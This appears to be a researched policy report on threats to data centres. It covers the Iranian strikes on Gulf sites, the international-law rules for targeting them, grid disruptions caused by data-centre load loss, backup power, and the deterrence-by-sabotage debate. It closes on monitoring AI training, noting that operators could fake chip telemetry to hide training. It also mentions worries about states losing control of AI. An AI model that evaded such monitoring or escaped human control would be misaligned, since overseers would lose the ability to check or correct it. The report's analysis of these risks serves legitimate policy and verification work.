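The UAE has begun to redesign its largest AI project because of the war. It had planned a single 5 GW campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Reuters, which spoke to six people familiar with the plans, reported that the UAE will now probably build a network of sites across the country instead. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is to stay where it is, with extra protection against air attack. Its first 200 MW were due to start operating in 2026.

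Officials are considering building some of the data centres underground and putting the most sensitive ones, such as those that hold military data, inside mountains. The new designs include equipment to jam the signals of drones and missiles, and interceptors to shoot them down. Blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling are also likely.

The changes are not final, and Reuters could not establish what they would cost or how long they would take. G42, which leads the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

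Dispersal limits how much one attack can destroy. If ten sites shared 5 GW equally, losing one would remove 10% of the capacity. But each site would need its own grid connection and some form of air defence. Dispersal suits inference better than training, since the chips in a training job must stay synchronised. Building underground protects the servers from blast but not the power lines that supply them.

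### A new kind of target, or an easy one?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a co-author of *The Compute Coalition*, called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come". He expects physical attacks on data centres to become more common as AI becomes more important, and not only in the Middle East.

The Georgia Tech analysis, by a doctoral researcher in international security, is more sceptical that warfare has changed. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and air defences stopped the vast majority. Of those that got through, only four hit data centres, and others hit airports and hotels. Data centres are large and fairly fragile, and these had no air defences of their own, so Iran may have hit them simply because it could.

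The low number of hits is weaker evidence against deliberate targeting than it looks, because no one has published how many of the intercepted drones were heading for data centres. Stray drones would also be unlikely to hit two AWS facilities in separate availability zones. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately, since its drones were accurate enough to hit such large buildings. Tasnim published its list of targets ten days after the first strikes, so the list cannot show what the Guards intended on 1 March. The attack in Bahrain the day after the threats of 31 March is better evidence of a policy.

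The two readings overlap. Iran could have chosen the data centres deliberately because they were easy to hit, and the Georgia Tech researcher also expects attacks on data centres in future wars. The readings differ on whether such attacks weaken an enemy's forces, which would make data centres a new class of strategic target, or mainly frighten investors and inconvenience the public, which would put them in the same category as the hotels and airports.

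The second description better fits the evidence so far. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings. It suggests Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to see whether any military system failed, or to make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* puts more weight on the Gulf states' decision to build their AI industry with the United States rather than China.

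The strikes had limited success in scaring investors, if that was Iran's aim. Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) argues that they were meant to create hesitation and failed. The UAE is still building, and in July Washington made it easier for the country to buy chips. But the redesign and insurance will probably require money and time. One person quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. A single cheap drone would be unlikely to destroy a whole campus, but a few can stop a business for more than six months, as happened at the AWS sites.

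In an interview on Dailymotion, Winter-Levy said he would put the most critical American computing clusters in the United States or close allies, where they are easier to protect, and still build other large sites in the Gulf. This makes sense if planners can tell in advance which clusters will be critical. Sites in the United States can also be attacked, and experts told Axios that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose in a war.

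### When a data centre is a lawful target

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on targeting. But its basic rules still bind them as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states. These rules apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war.

A data centre is by default a civilian object, which no one may attack. It becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its loss, in the circumstances at the time, would give the attacker a definite military advantage.

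The first part is fairly easy to meet. A data centre makes an effective contribution if it stores intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel files on park rangers. Each data centre must itself make that contribution. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon shows that some of its data centres serve the American armed forces, but not that the ones in the UAE did, and Just Security concludes that a contract alone cannot make a building a lawful target.

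Past work is also not enough to make a data centre a lawful target. The Intercept (2026) asked whether an Amazon site that had been used to help build Anthropic's Claude was now the equivalent of a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, replied that it depended on how the site was being used when the bomb hit. He said it could be a target if engineers were using it at that time to refine a model for military operations.

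The second part, definite advantage, means a concrete gain rather than a hypothetical one. Backups can reduce that gain. If an air force keeps the same files in three data centres, destroying one gains the enemy very little, because the air force can still read the files in the other two. Just Security accepts that the building is still a military objective, but says the smaller gain justifies less harm to civilians. UNIDIR, by contrast, says the attacker must assess the advantage independently of any backup.

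Just Security's approach seems better. If having backups made a data centre an unlawful target, an army could protect any data centre by copying its files. But if attackers ignored backups, they could justify heavy civilian harm by citing a military advantage they would never get. The argument about backups has less force for AI chips, which can't be copied like files.

On the prevailing view, an object whose status is uncertain counts as civilian, and an attacker needs reliable information before it strikes. Iranian media reported that the purpose of the strikes was "to identify the role" of the data centres in supporting the enemy. Taken literally, this is close to an admission that Iran did not know what that role was, and an attacker may not bomb a building to find out what is inside. But the wording may not be exact, because The Intercept says the aim was to "highlight" that role, which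 would imply that Iran thought it already knew.

Cloud computing makes it harder to resolve doubt about whether a data centre is a military objective. Providers do not publish which customers use which building, and they can move work from one region to another with little interruption. A data centre that was a military objective in the morning might hold only civilian work by the evening. Its legal status depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, and intelligence about a data centre can go out of date much faster than intelligence about a tank factory.

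### Civilian servers in a shared building

The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a military objective if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm, such as checking the target and choosing a less destructive weapon.

Lawyers disagree about how to apply these rules to a building that serves both military and civilian users. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 servers, of which the air force uses 1,000 and civilians use the rest. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective, because no one can bomb the 1,000 servers without damaging the others. In their view, the attacker can ignore the loss of the 19,000 civilian servers. Others, most prominently the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), hold that the attacker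 must weigh that loss against the military advantage, and must use a narrower method if one is feasible, such as a cyber operation against the military servers only.

Under both views, an attacker must consider harm to the staff inside, the neighbours, and anyone likely to die because a hospital loses its systems. Inconvenience does not count, so trouble with a banking app would matter only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The law is also unsettled on whether data is itself an object. If it is not, the permanent loss of civilian records in Bahrain might not count in itself, however much it hurt their owners.

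Technicians are civilians and are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy might argue that engineers who refine AI models for identifying targets are taking a direct part. The argument seems much weaker for people who do routine maintenance at a shared data centre, but UNIDIR regards the question as open.

A defending state must also take feasible steps to protect its own civilians from attack, which may include keeping military work out of buildings that civilians depend on. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. The UAE's idea of putting military data inside mountains could have the same benefit. But commercial clouds usually run different customers' work on the same machines and separate it with software. Hickey and colleagues think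 many companies cannot yet separate it physically. Physical separation would also remove some of the benefit the armed forces get from renting from a large provider.

### Were the strikes unlawful?

Moffet and Travers, writing on the international law blog Opinio Juris, call the Iranian strikes "likely war crimes" and say that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. Just Security is more cautious, saying that the strikes were unlawful unless an armed force was using the buildings or was almost certain to do so, in which case there is too little public information to judge.

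Both articles say that no public evidence shows military use of the data centres. They disagree mainly about what follows if there was military use. Moffet and Travers argue that an attack on a shared data centre may be indiscriminate because a drone cannot single out the military servers. Just Security reports the opposite inference, that the whole building is a lawful target because nobody can divide it, at least on the American and Israeli view.

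Moffet and Travers have the better case on these particular strikes, because the burden was on Iran to have good information beforehand and it has published none. That conclusion holds whichever side is right about shared buildings. Whether the strikes were war crimes also depends on what the people who ordered them knew and intended. The claim that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres goes too far, since even Moffet and Travers accept that a data centre inside a secure military area can be a lawful target.

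The same test applies to the strikes in Tehran, where public facts are also scarce. Moffet and Travers say they cannot judge these strikes, but that such attacks risk being unlawful. The lawfulness of the strike on the Bank Sepah site would depend largely on whether its computers were doing work for the armed forces or only helping to finance the state.

Most governments and lawyers do not accept that an object becomes a lawful target because it helps fund a war. The United States takes a broader view and counts objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight, such as oil for export. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (July 2026) rejects that view because almost any business could then qualify. An enemy could use the American argument to justify attacking American data centres, by claiming that their income helps pay for America's wars.

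### The same rules for power stations

A power station is also a civilian object until it meets both parts of the test. If it supplies a military command post, it makes an effective contribution, even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. But the attacker must assess each station separately and cannot declare a country's whole energy sector a military objective. A campaign against an entire grid is therefore much harder to justify than a strike on one plant.

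| Question | Data centre | Power station |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help the armed forces? | Hard to see from outside | Often easier to trace |
| What would the attacker gain? | Less if copies or spare chips exist elsewhere | Less if the grid or generators can replace it |
| Can the attacker foresee civilian harm? | Often difficult, since its customers are hidden | Usually, since hospitals and water systems need power |
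| Does it have special protection? | None as a data centre | Yes, for nuclear stations and dams |

Doubt is therefore the main legal obstacle to attacking a data centre, while proportionality is more often the obstacle to attacking a power station. An attacker must count the deaths and illness it can reasonably foresee when pumps, sewage works and hospitals lose electricity. After Iraq in 1991 and Ukraine since 2022, any planner should foresee those effects. The military gain may also be small, because if headquarters have generators, as Griffith saw as a prisoner in Baghdad, bombing the public supply harms them less than it harms the people around them.

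Nuclear stations and dams have extra legal protection because an attack could release radiation or floodwater. Additional Protocol I forbids most such attacks even when the site is a military objective. Russia and Ukraine have accepted that rule, while states outside the treaty have a looser duty to take particular care.

Retaliation does not exempt an attack from these rules. In April an Iranian general threatened Stargate UAE if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination works. The Revolutionary Guards described their July attack in Bahrain as a response to American strikes on a nuclear power station under construction in Iran. Also in July, Trump threatened to destroy a bridge or power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz.

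A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy obey the law. The law allows reprisals only as a last resort and under strict conditions, one of which is that they must be against the state that broke the law. Bahrain and the UAE did not bomb the Iranian power station, so Iran could not lawfully take reprisals against them for it. Just Security concludes that carrying out Trump's threat would be unlawful unless each bridge or plant was itself a military objective.

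The private gas plants that developers now build beside data centres could be easier to classify than a public power station or a shared cloud site. If such a plant supplies only a data centre that works for the armed forces, it makes an effective contribution to military action by powering that work, and few civilians would lose electricity if it stopped. If it also sells power to the local grid, the attacker has to consider the homes and hospitals that depend on it.

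## How can the power grid and data centres disrupt each other?

Data centres and the grid can seriously harm each other even when nobody attacks either. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on one power line in Northern Virginia caused data centres to stop drawing about 3,800 MW without warning, nearly the output of four large nuclear reactors. The grid coped, but this was the third such event in the area in two years and by far the largest.

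### Why supply must match demand

A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants have to produce it as customers use it. In most plants, steam, water or hot gas turns a heavy rotor, and the load on the grid acts as a brake. In North America, the rotors turn in step with a current that alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). The rotors slow and the frequency falls when customers suddenly use more power, and the reverse happens when a large load disappears. The rotors' momentum gives automatic controls a few seconds to adjust the flow of steam, water or fuel. If the frequency moves too far from 60 Hz, protective equipment disconnects power plants, which can turn a disturbance into a blackout.

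Voltage is a more local problem. Heavily loaded lines tend to lower it, so utilities install banks of capacitors to raise it. If a large load suddenly disconnects, the lines carry less power but the capacitors keep raising the voltage, so it jumps.

### Six faults in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line. The failure caused an electrical fault, and circuit breakers cut off the line in 42 milliseconds. This account comes from *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the American grid.

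Many faults on overhead lines clear immediately, so the breakers automatically reconnect the line to see whether it works. This line's controls tried three times from each end, and the first attempts from the two ends were simultaneous. But the damage was permanent, so every attempt recreated the fault.

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
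| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

During the dips, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The data centres' backup systems took over, as their owners intended. A battery system typically returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but a system that uses a flywheel and a diesel engine usually stays on until a technician switches it back. Some owners had also installed controls that counted the dips. These typically moved the site to backup power after three dips in a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand.

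The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, out of roughly 1,500 MW in all, and stayed off for hours. The utility had not disconnected any of these customers.

The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC judged that neither reached a dangerous level.

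The figures give a rough idea of how much load the network could lose before frequency became a problem:

1,500 MW ÷ 0.047 Hz = about 32,000 MW per hertz

At that rate, losing 3,800 MW would raise the frequency by only about 0.12 Hz. The response varies with how many power plants are running, but Virginia belongs to a network that covers most of eastern North America, and the network's size helps limit the change. The same loss would matter much more on a small island grid such as Ireland's.

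NERC concluded that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of large customers. It advised utilities to obtain models of how data centres respond to faults, study how much load a fault could remove, and allow for this when setting automatic reconnection. It also wanted agreements on how quickly the sites could resume drawing grid power, because 1,260 MW of demand returning at once would push demand above supply.

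### The events of 2025 and 2026

According to PJM, about another 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid in the same part of Virginia on 17 February 2025. In January 2026, NERC (2026) published a review of similar load losses at cryptocurrency mines.

The event of July 2026 began at 7:56 a.m., when protective equipment correctly removed a damaged 230,000-volt line from service. Data centres then disconnected 2,970 MW of load. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, with a load of 1,099 MW, to disconnect. Together, the two loads slightly exceed the fall in PJM's total load, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, perhaps because other demand changed at the same time. Sensors from Washington to Chicago detected the disturbance, as McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*.

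PJM's operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30, and the grid suffered no significant harm. This is good evidence that a large, well-run grid can withstand losing almost 4% of its load at once. Future losses may be harder to manage, however, because this one was two and a half times the 2024 loss, one set of disconnections caused another, and developers plan many more data centres in the region.

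Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Their owners would reply that they were protecting expensive computers, and that one site running on its own generators for a few hours does no harm. Both are right, and the situation is a clear example of an externality in Ding and Dafoe's sense, because the owner pays only for a little diesel while everyone else on the grid bears the risk when dozens of sites react together.

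### From warnings to rules

NERC first asked utilities about these risks in a "Level 2" alert in September 2025. Their answers showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). This Level 3 alert, issued on 4 May 2026, listed seven "essential actions", including collecting data on each site's backup settings, testing new sites before they open, installing fault recorders and setting up direct communication between grid operators and data centres. Utilities had to report their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

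On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the federal regulator FERC ordered NERC in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. NERC's proposals would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100,000 volts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November and that PJM submitted its own separately.

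NERC's size threshold could leave a gap where many ordinary data centres cluster. Sixty 25 MW sites, each too small for the rule, would together equal the 1,500 MW load loss of 2024. The first standards cover studies, operating data and monitoring (NERC, 2026), but do not set a minimum for "ride-through", a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM expects national ride-through requirements in 2027.

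Regional grid operators and utilities have moved faster. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, compare their rules:

| Grid operator or utility | Main requirement for data centres | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | Return to 90% of earlier load within 2 seconds of voltage recovering | Approved |
| Midwest (MISO) | The same within 1 second | Draft |
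| PJM | The same within 2 seconds | Proposed |
| Dominion, Virginia | Ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50–70 milliseconds each | Established |
| AEP, several PJM states | Ride through at least two voltage disturbances in a row | Established |

Dominion's rule closely matches the sequence of dips in July 2024. A site that met only AEP's minimum might still have disconnected from the grid at the third dip.

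Texas regulators approved their ride-through rule in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). But it exempts sites that were running, or had permission to connect, by 14 November 2025, so it will reduce the danger only as newer sites replace or outnumber older ones. PJM's requirements would apply to, among others, large sites that enter its study process from 1 November 2026 (PJM, 2026).

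Wind and solar farms once had the same problem because their owners had set the power electronics to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for these farms in 2019. Many data centres could probably also stay connected through more disturbances by changing settings, which is much quicker than building power lines, though some older backup systems may need new hardware.

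### Smoothing the load of AI training

AI training can disturb a grid even when nothing has failed, because its chips start and stop together. The IEA reports that the load can change by more than 50% of a site's rated capacity within a second. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes load reductions and large oscillations that develop in seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond.

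Regular swings in power demand are a particular worry because a turbine's shaft twists slightly back and forth at a natural rhythm, and repeated pushes at that rhythm can build up, as they do on a playground swing. Dozens of scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that AI power swings can "cause physical damage" to the grid, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. Their warning deserves some weight because their companies make the chips or run the training jobs, but it describes damage that could happen, not damage that AI has already caused.

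Batteries can absorb these swings without storing much energy. Suppose the load of a 1 GW site falls by 500 MW. Filling the gap for one second takes:

500 MW × 1 second = 0.14 MWh

Power plants would need longer to reduce their output gradually. If the battery spreads the fall evenly over five minutes, it has to absorb half of 500 MW on average:

½ × 500 MW × 5/60 hours = about 21 MWh

The battery must therefore charge and discharge very quickly, but it does not need to last for hours. Companies can also limit how abruptly chips change their power use, or give idle chips pointless calculations to keep the load steady, though that wastes electricity.

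A data centre can also help the grid if its operator reduces the load on request. Training suits this better than inference because a training job can save its progress and pause, whereas customers would notice at once if inference stopped. Spreading a reduction of 1,500 MW over half an hour lowers the load by 50 MW a minute, which is much more gradual than the change PJM's operators corrected in nine minutes. The same reduction can therefore be useful or dangerous, depending on whether grid operators know it is coming.

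### How long a data centre can run alone

A data centre's batteries typically last for minutes, long enough for the generators to start. After that, how long the data centre can run depends on fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours' supply on site, and many operators keep enough for one to three days. Few operators publish their reserves, so these are typical figures rather than an industry-wide measurement.

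Larger sites are much harder to refuel. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, and a big generator turns roughly 40% of it into electricity. A 100 MW site would need:

100,000 kW × 24 hours ÷ 4 kWh per litre = 600,000 litres a day

A 100 MW data centre running on diesel generators would need about 20 road tankers of fuel a day. A 1 GW campus would need about 200, or one every seven minutes, while hospitals and water companies were also ordering diesel. Diesel alone therefore looks impractical as long-term backup for a whole AI campus. An operator who stopped training and cut the load to a fifth could make three days' fuel last about 15 days.

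On-site generators also need a working fuel supply. After Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan in 2012, staff and customers of one hosting company carried diesel up 17 floors by hand because water had disabled the fuel pumps in the basement. Sites with their own gas plants don't need diesel deliveries by tanker, but they depend on a pipeline. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts shut down some gas supply equipment, which left power stations with even less fuel.

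At some sites, cooling water can run out before diesel. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a 100 MW site that shed all its heat this way would use 3.6 million litres a day, six times the volume of diesel it would burn. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, so a power cut can also interrupt the water supply, as has happened in Kyiv. Sites that recirculate their liquid and cool it with fans need very little water but use more electricity.

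Standby generators become less reliable in a blackout lasting weeks, because they need new oil and filters after a few hundred hours of running, and parts if they break down. An operator with spare generators can service one while the others run. But maintaining the generators is not enough if the site's main transformer has failed, since a replacement may take years to arrive.

### Intruders in utility networks

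In February 2024, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. In some cases it had been there for at least five years. The security company Dragos says the group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. China denies involvement.

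The agencies also said, with high confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. They inferred this largely from the choice of victims, many of which had little worth spying on. The inference is reasonable, but access to a utility's office network does not by itself give control of its circuit breakers, and the public evidence does not establish how many victims the group could have blacked out.

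Hackers can cut off electricity. In December 2015, an attack that the United States later attributed to Russian military intelligence left about 225,000 Ukrainian customers without power for up to six hours. Crews restored the supply by operating the equipment by hand. A highly automated utility with few field staff might take longer to restore power.

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. Targeting is weaker evidence than a successful intrusion, and AI-enabled campaigns are not necessarily backed by governments.

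Data centres have their own control systems for cooling, generators and batteries. In March 2022 CISA and the Department of Energy warned that intruders were getting into internet-connected backup power units, often because owners had never changed the default passwords, and advised owners to disconnect the units from the internet. An attack that shuts down a major data centre through such systems is still hypothetical, as is a deliberate repeat of the Virginia events. PJM treats all of those events as responses to ordinary faults.

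### Foreign transformers and batteries

When a country buys foreign grid equipment, the supplier might stop deliveries, or someone might use the equipment to interfere with the grid. For transformers, the main danger is delay. Imports met about 80% of American demand for large transformers in 2019, according to a Department of Energy review, but many came from friendly countries such as Mexico and South Korea. Transformers are mostly steel, copper and oil. Their monitoring and control equipment can contain electronics, but a transformer still gives an intruder fewer ways to interfere than a device that runs on software.

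Batteries and inverters are more exposed because manufacturers often update and monitor them remotely. Inverters are the power electronics that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. The story relied on two anonymous sources, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Such a device could let someone get past a firewall, but it could also be an ordinary part that the supplier failed to list. Reuters gave no evidence that anyone had used one to disrupt a grid.

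Data-centre owners who buy batteries to smooth their load may therefore reduce one risk to the grid while adding another. They can limit the added risk by blocking unneeded remote connections and testing updates before installing them. Buying from other countries would also help, but would probably cost more and take longer.

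## Could rival states monitor or threaten one another's data centres to keep the peace?

Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed that a few drones can close a data centre for months. This kind of vulnerability could help prevent a war over AI, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give a rival lasting dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

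### The case for deterrence by sabotage

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it against critics, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, summarise it before rejecting it. Its premises are roughly these:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that even its rivals' nuclear forces might no longer deter it.
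2. Rivals could not trust that state to use its power peacefully, or to keep control of the AI.
3. They would therefore rather risk a conflict than let the project succeed.
4. They could disrupt the project, because it would need billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and most AI companies have poor security.
5. Each state, expecting sabotage, would hold back from the most threatening research and accept limits that also bind its rivals.

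Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would gain a decisive lead, since China has been only months behind the United States and could steal a leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

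Sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes and, as a last resort, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The early steps would give the rival a chance to back down.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly lacks several of them. The table shows five of the seven.

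| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear launch | No agreed threshold |
| Warning | Missiles are visible in flight | A rival's progress may be hidden |
| Attribution | The attacker is known | The attacker may be unknown |
| Ability to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Uncertain |
| Effect of the response | Near-certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |

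Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation. A state would disrupt a project before it succeeded, so it would not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat could work even if nobody knew who had caused the disruption. This deals with two of the five differences but makes the lack of a clear trigger more serious. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, based on its judgement of what its rival's computers are doing, whereas a nuclear power only has to respond to an attack it can see.

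### Why the threat might fail

States would find it difficult to judge when to attack a rival's AI project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that AI companies cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after the main training run. AI also takes over research gradually, so a state might never see a moment that clearly justified an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on a threshold that outsiders cannot monitor without inspections.

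Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could begin with ordinary spying and agree on inspections later. They expect a recursion to take months or years, and think vague thresholds can still deter. As evidence, they note that no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. This evidence is weak because a rival might be saving such an attack for a war, as American agencies believe the Volt Typhoon hackers were doing.

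Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from one made before the damage. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

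Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, made a related objection in 2025. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Suppose a government thinks that finishing first is worth 100 times what it still has to spend. If sabotage has a 99% chance of stopping the project, the expected gain from continuing is:

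1% × 100 = 1

This only equals the remaining cost, so the government would gain on average by continuing if the chance of sabotage were any lower. A cautious government might stop sooner, and one that feared losing control of the AI would value finishing less. But if sabotage is far from certain to work, the threat needs further punishment behind it, such as attacks on other targets, which makes a wider war more likely.

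Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and the threat might steer it away from the riskiest research. They hope this would give states some years to build a more dependable system. A delay would serve that more modest aim, but it might not justify the risk of an attack.

Dispersal could weaken the threat further. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could move training to other sites, spread it over several, or put it underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that more efficient methods will eventually let developers advance AI without big data centres. A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states could agree to keep their computing concentrated and unhardened. States that valued stability more than their lead might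 agree to this, but they would be leaving some of their most valuable assets open to attack.

Those exposed sites could tempt a rival to strike early. Rehman and colleagues warned of attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, but a policy of leaving sites vulnerable would increase the danger. Protecting sites only from hackers is also risky. *Against racing to AGI* notes that missiles might then be the only effective threat left. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the work.

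Later work from RAND focuses more on surviving the transition to advanced AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not depend on winning the AI race, slowing it down, or judging a rival's progress from outside. But resilience might not be enough if one state could gain overwhelming power within months. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

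Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers commissioned with RAND, discusses whether the greatest danger is the ambiguous period before AI matches human abilities or the race itself. Better monitoring would reduce the ambiguity but not remove the incentive to race.

MIRI would move the threshold much earlier, to things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing. States could also monitor these facilities under an agreement, without threatening to bomb them.

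### What outsiders can see

Power lines, cooling equipment and heat make a large data centre hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines serving aluminium smelters, which need comparable amounts of power. It also considers electricity records less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments might be more willing to share them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that infrared images can show whether a site is in use, because constantly running chips keep its temperature within a narrow range all day.

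Smaller sites are much easier to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out what would be visible at different sizes, measured in H100 equivalents:

| Size (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
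| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container |

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few for a precise error rate, because a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, but the result fits the change in cooling equipment. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because a 100 kW data centre uses about as much power as each of millions of other businesses.

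Chip sales provide another check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known corporate owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips perform like H100s, they have more computing power than the Amazon campus that serves Anthropic. Smaller companies are probably using most of them for ordinary work, but a determined state might be able to hide a similar number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining images with suppliers' records and inspections, but accepts that these methods might miss an underwater site or one with very good security.

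None of these methods can identify which model a site is training or which customer is paying for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. An agreement that limited training but allowed inference would therefore need sensors inside the site or on its power supply.

### Catching hidden training

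Researchers have begun to test sensors that could detect AI training, including when operators try to disguise it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, memory use and power. The classifier told training from other work 98.2% of the time across nine types of chip, but it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. An operator who controls the software could also fake the readings, so the method needs tamper-proof hardware.

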